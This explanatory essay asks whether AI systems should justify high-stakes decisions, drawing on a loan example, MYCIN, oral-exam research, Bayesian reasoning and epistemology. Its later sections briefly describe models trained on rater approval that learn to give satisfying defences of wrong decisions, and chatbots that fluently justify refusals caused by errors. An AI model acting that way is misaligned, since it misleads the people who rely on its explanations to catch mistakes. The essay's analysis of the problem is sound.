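# Should an AI have to justify its decisions? Explanation as a test of whether a high-stakes decision was adequately reasoned

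## What does it mean to ask an AI to justify a decision?

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which treatment a patient receives or how risky it would be to release a prisoner. Even the builders of many of these systems cannot follow in detail how they work. A common response is that such a system should have to give reasons for its decisions and defend them under questioning, as a student does in an oral exam. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawmakers have made this demand since the 1970s, but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

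Suppose a bank uses a model, a program that takes facts about a loan applicant and estimates the chance that they will default (fail to repay). The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.20.

| Applicant | Estimated chance of default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, no missed payments | 0.10 | Loan |
| Low income, no missed payments | 0.16 | Loan |
| Ordinary income, missed payments | 0.18 | Loan |
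| Low income and missed payments | 0.27 | Refusal |

One applicant has both a low income and a record of missed payments. The bank refuses her, and she asks why.

She might want to know what the system did, which is easy to answer. The model produced 0.27, the software compared it with 0.20, and a refusal went out. Nobody disputes this, but it probably won't satisfy her.

More likely she wants to know what about her led to the refusal. An honest answer has to name both her missed payments and her low income, because she would have had the loan if either had been absent. Without the missed payments her estimate would have been 0.16, and with an ordinary income it would have been 0.18. The two factors also interact. Low income alone adds 0.06 to the lowest estimate in the table and missed payments alone add 0.08, but together they add 0.17, which is 0.03 more than the sum of their separate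 effects.

Or she may be asking whether the refusal was right. If the model is accurate, 0.27 means that about 27 of every hundred applicants like her would default, so the bank can be reasonable in refusing her even if she would have repaid. The cut-off depends on the bank's profits and losses, not on her. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank a profit *g* and a default costs it a loss *l*. Lending to someone with default probability *p* is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*, or when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). A cut-off of 0.20 therefore suits a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. If it lost only twice as much, the cut-off would be about 0.33 and she would get the loan. An explanation of how the model arrived at 0.27, however detailed, would not show whether the cut-off was right or whether a bank should hold a low income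 against people.

Finally, someone has to answer for the refusal, whether that is the bank, the firm that sold it the model, or the manager who picked 0.20. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (2019) points out that a system can explain its output without addressing who is responsible for it, and that people who disagree with an output also need recourse, a way to get it changed.

An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about, while a justification is an account of why it is right, or at least acceptable. A decision can have one without the other. If a bank refused an applicant because of a typing error in the income field, it could explain the refusal completely but not justify it. If a clerk refused her on the toss of a coin, he might later find a good case for refusing her, but that case would not explain why he did. The demand for justification matters most for high-stakes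 decisions, which are those with serious effects on someone's health, liberty, money, work or rights. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

It also matters how much of the decision the software makes. The invented bank has fully automated its refusals, so no human looks at the file. If a loan officer saw the 0.27, read the application and then decided for herself, the model would be giving decision support, and both she and the software could be asked for reasons.

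So far the model could be anything, even a short formula. Explaining a decision becomes harder when the model is a deep network, the kind of system behind most recent AI, because nobody writes its rules. A deep network is made of layers of simple units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. To train a lending model, engineers feed in the records of past borrowers and compare each output with what the borrower did. A procedure called back-propagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the estimates become good. Nobody types in a rule that missed payments matter more when income is low, and anything like that the network has learned is spread across its weights. In *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, an article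 for MIT Technology Review, Will Knight (2017) describes the machine as in effect programming itself. The result is often an opaque system, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even with full access to it.

### The demand in its strongest form

In *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence held that nobody should deploy a system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it ...". The committee accepted that this might delay particular uses of deep networks for which thorough explanations were not yet possible, until someone found another solution. In some safety-critical fields, it also wanted regulators to have the power to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less powerful and less accurate.

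Personal loans fall within the intended range, since the committee lists them with courts, healthcare, autonomous vehicles and weapons as areas where witnesses thought a high degree of intelligibility was necessary.

It is less clear what the bank would have to do to comply. The rule is a condition on deployment, so the bank would need to show, before it refused anyone, that its model could account for future refusals. But the committee's sentence does not specify whether people must be able to explain the decision process in advance or discover it afterwards, by testing the system in the same circumstances. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, had told the committee that any such law must choose between these two requirements.

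It also asks for an explanation, not a justification. The committee described explainability as a system's ability to set out the information and logic behind its decisions. A lender that gave a complete and truthful account of its model's foolish rule would seem to pass, unless "satisfactory" also covers the quality of the reasons, which the committee did not say. It did say that the right explanation depends on the audience, since the owner of a self-driving car and an accident investigator need different things. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that people have to be able to understand the information to some extent and criticise it, which comes closer to what the loan applicant wants.

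The phrase about decisions the system "will take" raises a further difficulty. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, gave evidence that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. More often, the software supports a human decision, as in detecting child abuse. The committee shared his worry about safeguards that apply only to decisions made solely by machine, yet its own standard best fits cases where the machine decides alone.

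Not everyone who gave evidence wanted a standard of this kind. A group from the University of Edinburgh considered the decisions of deep networks completely unintelligible and proposed licensing critical systems on the results of standardised tests, regardless of how the systems worked internally. Other witnesses thought it unrealistic to ask more of machines than of people, whose decisions can be just as hard to understand. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy replied in the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI, and that achieving transparency in deep learning was in some cases "prohibitively difficult". The health department objected that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning. It preferred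 partial measures such as counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. A loan applicant, for example, would be told that they would have had the loan if they had missed no payments.

The Lords' standard does have the drawback raised in that reply, since a hospital that waits for a full explanation may withhold a tool that works. But this does not show that the partial measures are enough. The applicant's counterfactual is true and useful, but it gives her no reason to think the bank was right.

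By 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had moved towards the Edinburgh position. In *Governance of AI*, it accepted that the reasoning of some models may be unknowable and emphasised testing their outputs. The broader debate about legislation has continued. A minister told the Lords in November 2025 that the UK already regulates AI context by context (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025), and a peer was still calling for a cross-sector AI Bill the following June (Hansard, 2026).

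The philosopher Daniel Dennett held machines to a higher standard than people. "If it can't do better than us at explaining what it's doing," he told Knight in 2017, "then don't trust it." A machine that explained itself exactly as well as a loan officer would fail this test. Dennett also wanted people to understand as well as possible how and why machines give their answers, and he advised being as cautious about machines' explanations as about each other's. His standard makes most sense if people are rather poor at explaining themselves. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whom Knight also interviewed, had a similar view of people but drew a more relaxed conclusion. He said that even a reasonable-sounding human explanation is probably incomplete, and that the same could well be true of AI, because some of intelligence may simply be instinctual or inscrutable. If Clune is right, neither people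 nor machines can give a "full" explanation.

### MYCIN, and why reciting rules was not enough

Asking a machine about its reasoning was once an ordinary part of using it. MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, identified the likely cause of an infection and recommended antibiotics. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) notes that MYCIN's builders wrote its roughly 500 rules by hand with help from medical experts, and that the program did not learn from its cases.

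Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter revised from a 1977 paper, reproduce part of a doctor's consultation with the program MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established, which is the result of a staining test, the organism's rod shape, and its ability to live with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply, which says that, given those facts, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program explains that the category helps to identify the organism, and prints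 another rule. The doctor can also type HOW and the number of any fact on the list to see how the program established it. For the stain, it prints "You said so", because the doctor supplied the result. For the organism's ability to live with or without oxygen, it cites a further rule.

This worked because MYCIN kept a tree of every goal, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded. It reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could settle it, and from those rules to the facts they required. To answer WHY, the program moved up the tree, and to answer HOW, it moved down. The rules were built from only sixty components, so the program could use templates to turn any rule into English. It could also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion by reporting what had blocked the rules that led there. These explanations were faithful, meaning that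 they reported what actually produced the answer.

Doctors seem to have wanted explanations badly. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports a ranking of fifteen abilities that such a medical system might have. Explaining its decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. MYCIN had a good explanation facility, but physicians never used the program routinely, according to *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026).

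William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that programs of this type answered only some of the questions doctors asked. He tested this with the Digitalis Advisor, which calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask any questions that occurred to them, which he answered while recording the sessions on tape. His *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) reports no formal analysis of the tapes, so they show what kinds of questions came up but not how often. Some users asked about method, such as how the program calculated a target level, and the program could answer those questions. Others asked questions such as why it recommended reducing the dose temporarily. Swartout had to explain that himself,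 telling them that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

Calcium is his clearest example. The old program could display its rule, which set a reduction factor of 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium through a drip. It could not explain that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over the pace-setting, and that together they can cause a dangerous rhythm. The programmer needed to know this to write the rule, but the program could follow the rule without it, just as a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. The doctor therefore learns from the rule what the program did, but not why that was reasonable.

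His remedy was to record the reasons while the program was being written. In a system called XPLAIN, a second program wrote the dosing program from two stores of knowledge. One held medical facts, such as what high calcium does to the heart. The other held principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient makes its harmful effects worse. XPLAIN broke the general goal of administering digitalis into smaller and smaller steps and recorded the fact and principle behind each one. When a doctor asked why, it looked up the record. Its justifications could go no further than the two stores, because people had supplied the principles and XPLAIN had no way to justify them.

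Justifications of this sort matter most in unusual cases. William Clancey observes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that an expert can break a rule in a difficult, non-standard case because he can reason about the rule's justification. A loan officer who knows why missed payments usually signal risk can disregard them for an applicant who missed hers during a month in hospital, but a program that has only the rule has no grounds for doing so.

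A lending program built like MYCIN could tell a refused applicant that her estimate was 0.27, that the limit was 0.20, and which rule about income and missed payments produced the estimate. This explanation would be true, but she could still fairly ask why anyone should accept the rule. With the Digitalis Advisor, there was a person to ask, because someone had known why calcium mattered before the program existed. Engineers who train a deep network on old loan records know why they chose the records, and the bank knows why it chose 0.20, but nobody needed to know why this combination of facts should produce an estimate of 0.27 to build the system.

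## What does an examination test, and does the comparison hold for machines?

Examiners can't look inside a student's head either, so they have long asked for more than the answer. Computer Weekly's *Grilling the answers* applies the maths teacher's rule, "show your working", to AI. A student can hand in written working, but in an oral examination, or viva, she also has to answer follow-up questions.

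Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. She writes 1/4, which is right. A teacher who marks only answers gives her full credit, while one who sees the crossed-out sixes knows that she was lucky. Requiring written working also makes it harder to get away with guessing or copying a neighbour's answer. But she could still copy the neighbour's working too, or find out the answer first and then write working that leads to it.

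An oral examiner can change the problem. If he gives her 13/39, she will cross out the threes and get 1/9 instead of 1/3. He can also ask when her method fails. A student who understands cancelling can explain that it works for a factor of both numbers, but not for a digit that merely appears in both. One who has memorized a correct procedure may simplify both fractions and still be unable to answer the question.

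For the bank's refusal, the written working would be a page listing the facts about the applicant, the model's estimate and the cut-off. Under questioning, the bank or its system would also have to say whether the refusal would stand if she had missed the payments while in hospital, and for whom the estimates are poor, such as new arrivals from abroad with no credit record. Good answers would give her more reason to accept the refusal than the page alone. How much more depends on how well the bank or its system could have answered if the refusal had been a mistake.

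### Questioning as a diagnostic test

A medical test is informative only if sick and healthy people tend to get different results, and the same goes for questioning. Suppose that 90% of the bank's decisions are right, meaning that a thorough review of the file would uphold them. Suppose also that questioning finds a flaw in the defence of 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, since even a sound decision can get a clumsy defence. A thousand decisions would then divide like this:

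| | Flaw found | Clean defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Share that are right | 60% | 95% | 90% |

Before any questioning, the bank can be 90% confident in a decision. A flawed defence lowers this to 60%, and a clean one raises it to about 95%. A decision with a flawed defence is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the bank should review the file rather than reverse the decision on that ground alone. The 150 flagged files contain 60 mistakes, compared with about 15 in 150 files picked at random, but another 40 mistakes are in files that weren't flagged.

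Bayes' rule gives the same results and shows why the test must distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. The odds that a decision is right start at 9 to 1. The new odds are the starting odds times the chance of seeing the result if the decision is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the decision is wrong. For a clean defence that ratio is 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, which makes the odds about 20 to 1. For a flaw it is 0.10/0.60, or one sixth, which makes them 3 to 2. If a system defends right and wrong decisions equally well, the ratio is 1 and the test is worthless, because confidence stays at 90% however good the defences sound.

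A second round of questioning helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first round's. In that case, two clean defences would raise confidence to about 98%, and two flawed ones would lower it to 20%. A second examiner who asks the same questions and misses the same flaws adds much less.

### How well oral examinations work with people

Much of the research on oral examinations comes from medicine, and its findings are unfavorable. Researchers usually express the consistency of marks as a number between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between candidates rather than luck with the examiner or the questions. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023) cites a 1989 study that found a consistency of 0.3 to 0.4 for unstructured orals and 0.7 to 0.8 when examiners used a structured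 rating procedure. Multiple-choice tests usually score above 0.8.

Using more examiners also makes results more consistent. *The place of the oral examination in today's assessment systems* (Davis and Karunathilake, 2005) reports a study in which consistency was 0.45 when the same examiner took a candidate through four cases. It rose to 0.69 with a new examiner for each case, and to 0.82 with eight cases and eight examiners. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026), a review of 102 studies, reports that a consistency of 0.80 requires six to ten cases or examiners.

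These figures are for marks given to candidates, whose ability the examiners sample through several cases. The loan applicant has only one case. The research therefore gives more support to examining a system on many decisions before a bank uses it than to drawing strong conclusions from its defence of any one decision.

Consistent marks can still measure the wrong thing. Examiners value oral examinations for probing a candidate's reasoning, but Davis and Karunathilake cite three studies in which the questions mostly tested recall. One, from 1966, looked at American specialty board examinations and found that "candidates rarely cite evidence for their answers". Davis and Karunathilake concluded that nobody had shown traditional orals to be suitable for high-stakes assessment.

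Reviewers also disagree about what correlations between oral examinations and other tests mean. Abuzied and Nabag treat a correlation of about 0.5 between structured orals and multiple-choice tests as evidence that the orals are valid. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found correlations with other examinations ranging from 0.10 to 0.74, and took the modest figures as a sign that orals measure something distinct, such as clinical reasoning. They may be right, but inconsistent marking would also produce low correlations. The finding that experienced candidates do better is more persuasive. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues cite one study in which results rose from 50% for trainee doctors in their third postgraduate year to 92% for those in their fifth.

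Examiners respond to manner as well as content. For *A surgery oral examination* (1995), Burchard, Rowland-Morin and colleagues had eight actors memorise transcripts of real examinations, and varied their speaking style, dress and answers. All three affected the scores that 140 American and Canadian surgeons gave to the videos. The surgeons agreed 86% of the time about good performances but only 67% about poor ones, so the researchers recommended using more than one examiner to confirm a poor performance. *Utility of an oral examination in a surgical clerkship* also found that the examination picked out the best students but could not separate middling from weak ones. This weakness is a problem for questioning machines, because the purpose is to find bad decisions.

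Fluent speakers have an advantage that may have nothing to do with what they know. About one adult in a hundred stammers, and an examiner can easily mistake a silent block for ignorance. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, worry that students with little practice at academic discussion may struggle to show what they know. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, points out that marking schemes often reward a "prompt and concise response", and wants universities to remove polish from their marking criteria. That seems right, although the surgeons' response to dress suggests that examiners can reward things no marking scheme mentions.

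### Why oral examinations have come back

Universities are nevertheless returning to oral exams, because a language model can now write a student's essay. Wright and Ji quote guidance from the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, that calls for more AI-free assessment, including vivas. Business schools are also reviving oral defences, according to *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, reports that the mathematician Richard Borcherds no longer marks homework for correctness, because doing so rewards students for using AI. Greenwood also cites a Cornell study of more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities, in which 9% said they had used generative AI to cheat.

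These examinations mainly serve to establish whose work it is. Nobody doubts that the bank's model produced its own estimate, so the most urgent reason for reviving the viva does not apply to machines.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has a related problem because AI tools can now produce papers that solve important open problems, and the people who submit them may not understand the results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* therefore requires every submission to the 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a length of 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible. AI may help with the slides but may not present them. Reviewers cannot question the author during a recording, so the video is closer to spoken working than to a viva. Live questioning would take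 a great deal of work, since STOC lists 1,665 submissions.

The rule treats the quality of a result and the author's grasp of it as separate matters. The paper must contain every claim and proof, and the video may not correct an error, so a good talk cannot make up for a bad paper. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a correct and important theorem could fail because its authors cannot explain it. This is defensible for a conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another's talks, but a patient's priority is a correct diagnosis.

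Universities have the same trouble with scale. Challen and Zilles (2026) report in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* that one recent final examination took twenty hours for forty students. They built an AI examiner that works by typed chat. It has two agents, both running on the language model GPT-5.2. An interviewer talks to the student, while a hidden evaluator holds the marking scheme and reference answers, grades each reply and tells the interviewer what to ask next. The interviewer never receives the reference answers, so in principle a student cannot talk it into revealing them. Students get full credit only for points they volunteer or produce after a general prompt, and partial credit if the interviewer has to ask about a specific detail.

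Challen and Zilles first tried the examiner on eleven simulated students, played by another language model. Ignorance was hard to simulate, because a model playing a student who has never understood the Turing test can still describe the test. They therefore made up a scientific method, the Korvath Procedure, and gave each simulated student only what that student was supposed to know about it. After some revisions, all eleven got the intended grade, including a failing grade for one that confidently made up its answers.

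Eleven real students then made 41 attempts in an AI literacy course, where the grades had no consequences. The examiner graded 40 of these and gave the top grade to 20. When a different model, Claude Fable 5, re-graded the finished transcripts, it matched the original grade only 35% of the time and gave only two top grades. GPT-5.2's own grades also changed about two-thirds of the time when it re-graded the whole transcripts, so the change of model was not the main cause. During the conversations, GPT-5.2 seems to have given students too much credit for points that detailed follow-up questions had drawn out of them. Human grading did not provide a firm standard either, since the two researchers independently marked ten transcripts and agreed exactly on six.

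Anyone who questions an AI about a decision can make the same mistake. Asking "Did you consider that she missed those payments while in hospital?" supplies the consideration that the questioner hoped to hear and invites a yes. The questioner will often also be in a worse position than Challen and Zilles' evaluator, because a disputed loan refusal has no reference answer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

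People who explain well also tend to reason well. A doctor would struggle to defend a diagnosis under questioning without knowing a good deal of medicine, and the same knowledge helps in making the diagnosis. The link is loose, because fluent speakers have an advantage and people can be wrong about their own reasons, but it lets an examiner infer how well someone reasons from how well they explain.

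Engineers can build a machine that has either ability without the other. The bank's model may estimate defaults very accurately but be unable to produce a sentence. If the bank attaches a chatbot to it, the chatbot can fluently explain any refusal, including one caused by a typing error in the income field. Questioning the chatbot is like examining a student's articulate friend, who has seen the answer but did not work it out. Rachel Thomas, then director of the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics, told Computer Weekly that a lender could turn someone down because of their gender and later say the reason was their credit score.

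A language model that makes the decision itself is more like a real candidate, because one network produces both the decision and the defence. Its defence may still have little to do with whether the decision was sound. In *AI and exam marking*, written just over two months after ChatGPT's release, Aloisi (2023) warned that such systems could give convincing explanations not based on facts. Models now get far more facts right, but a more capable model may also be better at defending its mistakes. Questioning works only if right decisions get noticeably better defences than wrong ones.

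Developers can also train a model on the examiner's approval. In a common method, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Students also prepare for their examiners, but a student takes only a few oral exams, while a model can learn from many thousands of rated answers. If the ratings depend on how satisfying a defence is, training will favour satisfying defences whether or not the decision was right.

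Suppose this training leaves the bank's decisions unchanged but makes flaws harder to find, so that questioners find one in 20% of the wrong decisions instead of 60%, and in 5% of the right ones instead of 10%. The pass rate would rise even though the test had become less reliable. Out of a thousand decisions, 935 would get a clean defence, up from 850, but the share of those that are right would fall from 95% to 91%.

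Challen and Zilles saw something similar happen to their examiner. They had revised it until it handled all eleven simulated students correctly. When they added a twelfth, which knew everything but volunteered nothing, the examiner gave it the top grade, although the marking scheme allowed at most the second-highest. Keeping some questions and examiners out of training is a sensible precaution.

Machines also respond differently from human candidates when someone repeats a question. A lending model like the bank's returns 0.27 every time it receives the same application. A language model's answers often vary, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. If the bank asks it twice to defend a refusal, it may give different reasons, so a good defence in one session does not guarantee a good one in the next. Small changes in the input can also change the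 output, which Aloisi listed among the barriers to letting AI mark high-stakes examinations.

But repetition also lets the examiner test a model in a way that is impossible with a human candidate. A student remembers a question she has already heard, whereas the bank can put the same application to a fresh copy of the model fifty times. It can also change one fact and run the decision again. If the model gives the applicant's missed payments as its reason for refusing her, but still refuses her in most runs when her payment record is clean, then the missed payments made little difference, however well the model defended its explanation.

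## Can a decision be well founded if the decider cannot say why?

The bank's model may be right about nearly every applicant even though its decisions come without reasons. Philosophers have long asked whether a person's judgement is well founded if it is reliable but the person cannot explain it. Some hold that people know something only if they can give reasons for it, and others that being reliably right is enough.

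### Knowledge with and without an account

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there just as well as one who knows the road. Meno asks why anyone should then value knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless they were tied down. True opinions also escape, he says, until someone ties them down with "an account of the reason why" (the translation used in the philosopher Sally Haslanger's class handout *Text Analysis Presentation*). An opinion that is right today can become wrong when conditions change, and someone who knows why it was right is more likely to notice.

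Plato returned to the idea in the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates examines the proposal that knowledge is true judgement together with an account. He supports it with the example of jurors who reach the right verdict on hearsay, but don't know it is right because only an eyewitness could know about the crime. Socrates then struggles to define an account. If it means putting a thought into words, almost anyone can do it. If it means listing a thing's parts, a child may spell one name correctly by luck and get the same syllable wrong in the next. If it means stating what sets the thing apart from everything else, one has to know that difference already, so the definition is circular. The dialogue ends without an answer.

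The modern version of this view owes most to Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that calling someone's state knowledge places it in the "space of reasons" rather than merely describing it. McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, quotes him as defining that space in terms of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". Robert Brandom built a theory of language on this idea. He argued that to assert something is to make a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons, and that whoever asserts it becomes responsible for defending it. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and may be as accurate as a person, but it has no idea that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green. On Brandom's view, the bank's model is much like the parrot. Its 0.27 becomes a claim about the applicant only when someone at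 the bank asserts it, and that person then owes her the reasons.

William Alston thought that philosophers who wrote this way had confused being justified in a belief, which is a state a person is in, with justifying it, which is something a person does. People are often justified in believing something without being able to justify it. For example, a man who recognises his sister's voice on the telephone is justified in believing that it is her, though he probably couldn't say which features of the voice he recognises.

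According to Alvin Goldman's theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce "beliefs that are true rather than false" (Goldman 1979, quoted in Schmidt and Blatt 2026, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*). The believer doesn't need to know what the process is or that it is reliable, so someone can be justified in a belief without being able to say why.

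The standard example is the chicken sexer, who sorts day-old chicks into males and females for a hatchery. In the philosophers' version, he is nearly always right but has no idea how. (Real trainees learn what to look for, so the example is partly fiction.) He can't justify his opinion about a particular chick, but a reliabilist would still call it justified, and the hatchery would be foolish to ignore it.

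Brandom accepted that the sexer might know which chicks are male, but he added that a hatchery manager who calls the sexer reliable has a reason to believe him. The manager can point out that the chicks the sexer called male last month have grown up to be cockerels. Somebody has to know that the sexer is reliable, even if nobody knows how he does it. This seems right, and for a bank or a hospital it matters more than whether the sexer himself has knowledge. If the manager had never checked, the sexer might be just as accurate, but the manager would have no grounds for relying on him.

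### Trusting a system on its record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. Their example is dose-AI, an invented system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Nobody can follow its calculations, but hospital staff are justified in believing a dose is correct if a reliable system produced it.

They also doubt that showing how the system works would help much. Engineers often try to explain an opaque model with a second program that displays which features mattered, for example as a heat map. But the doctor understands the second program no better than the first, and so needs a reason to trust it too. This is a good objection to relying on such programs untested, but it does not apply to a model simple enough for a person to read directly.

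Reliability (how often a system's decisions of a given kind are right) is not something anyone can read off a single test score. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of it from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers check the system's answers against known solutions and against experimental data.
- They vary its assumptions to find out whether a result depends on some quirk of the model.
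- They look at how similar methods have succeeded or failed in the past.
- Experts in the field judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma would count some insight into how a system works as a further indicator, but not a sufficient one. They also note that reliability depends on where people use the system. Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, regards this problem as one of the two real dangers of opacity in medicine, because opacity can leave doctors unable to tell whether a model will work on patients unlike those it learned from. The other danger is that doctors and models may work together badly.

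A system can be highly accurate and still fail by these standards. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) discusses a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. Some showed people who had been convicted of a crime or were wanted by the police, and the rest showed people with no convictions. The network put about 95% of the faces in the right group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán nevertheless calls it unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in criminology links crime to the distance between a person's eyes.

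Durán's verdict is surely correct, but rejecting an accurate system because nobody can say why it should work is a demand for reasons. It demands less than an explanation of the network's output for each face, since a criminologist can make the objection without looking inside the network. Still, a reliabilist who relies on expert judgement in this way depends partly on explanation.

An unknown mechanism is not enough reason to reject a method, because many medical treatments worked before anyone knew why. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for decades before pharmacologists discovered how it acts. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would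 prevent recurrence, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers had expected to protect them. More of them got cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises a 2019 argument about AI by the philosopher Alex John London. London argues that where doctors don't understand the underlying causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy harms patients, because a less accurate system misses diseases and sends people for needless tests. Critics can't reply that human doctors explain themselves better, since in these areas doctors often have no explanation either.

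Aspirin has been well tested, unlike the face network. In a trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so a difference between the groups is very probably due to the drug. Wu and Zhang's labels recorded what the police and courts had done, not who had committed a crime, and their two sets of photographs may have differed in ways unrelated to either. London's argument therefore supports opaque systems that have passed a trial of the decision they will make. It gives much less support to a network that has only scored well on old records.

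Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and questions whether opacity is a problem in itself. People want to understand an algorithm as a means to some other goal, which they may be able to reach directly. If they want to be justified in believing its output, a record of reliability is enough. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can compare its results across groups. The bank could check whether borrowers from one district defaulted less often than others with the same estimate, without knowing how the network arrived at any of the estimates. A lower default rate would suggest that the model overstates their risk.

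Knowing that an estimate is reliable does not settle what to do with it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of blood infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby might never fall ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. Buijsman likewise distinguishes being justified in believing an output from being justified in using the system, and adds that accurate systems can still lead to poor decisions once people have to work with them. In the loan applicant's case, reliability could show that 0.27 is a sound estimate, but not that the bank should set its cutoff at 0.20.

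Schmidt and Blatt want three changes to computational reliabilism. First, they argue that reliability should be judged for the person and the system together. A robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A novice takes this as certain, while an operator who knows the system's limits looks again, so the same output leads the operator to a reliable belief and the novice to an unreliable one. Second, they argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. Average accuracy doesn't show how serious the errors are. A dosing system that is right 99% of the time might be slightly off in the remaining cases, or it might kill the patient. Durán has tried to address these rare but serious errors by adding conditions to his theory. Third, Schmidt and Blatt insist that someone must be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, which for most people will mean relying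 on an independent certifier. This requirement is very close to Brandom's point about the hatchery manager.

### A silent system against one that gives reasons

Jasmine Leonard, writing for the Royal Society of Arts in 2018, thought that the best reason to disregard a system's prediction is that a more accurate system predicts something else. If so, when two systems' predictions differ, people should choose the one that is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons over the one that is right 80% of the time and gives them.

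This is a sound starting point. Suppose both systems answer yes or no to loan applications and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 206 of every thousand applications, and the system that gives no reasons will be right in 198 of those cases, or 96%.

But suppose the silent system refuses a man whom the second system would accept, and the second system's reason is that his application gives his monthly income as £310 while his payslip shows £3,100. A loan officer checks the payslip and confirms this. The silent system's 99% record covers all applications, and very few of those had an income wrong by a factor of ten. Its record on those few may be dreadful. Philosophers who want AI to justify its decisions rightly conclude that a good reason can defeat a better record in a particular case, which Leonard's rule doesn't allow for because it leaves out evidence about the case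 itself.

The system that gives reasons will also give them in the 20% of cases it gets wrong, and some will sound convincing. Defenders of the argument rightly answer that a good reason has force whether or not people are skilled at recognising it, but that is little help to a loan officer who can't tell good reasons from bad ones. The payslip settles the matter because she can check it without trusting either system.

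The earlier diagnostic test can show how strong a reason has to be. In that test, questioning found a flaw in the defence of 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. The table below extends the calculation from 90% reliability to other levels, and adds a rarer kind of flaw that turns up in 60% of wrong decisions but only 0.5% of right ones.

| Reliability before questioning | Confidence after a common flaw (10% of right decisions) | Confidence after a rare flaw (0.5% of right decisions) |
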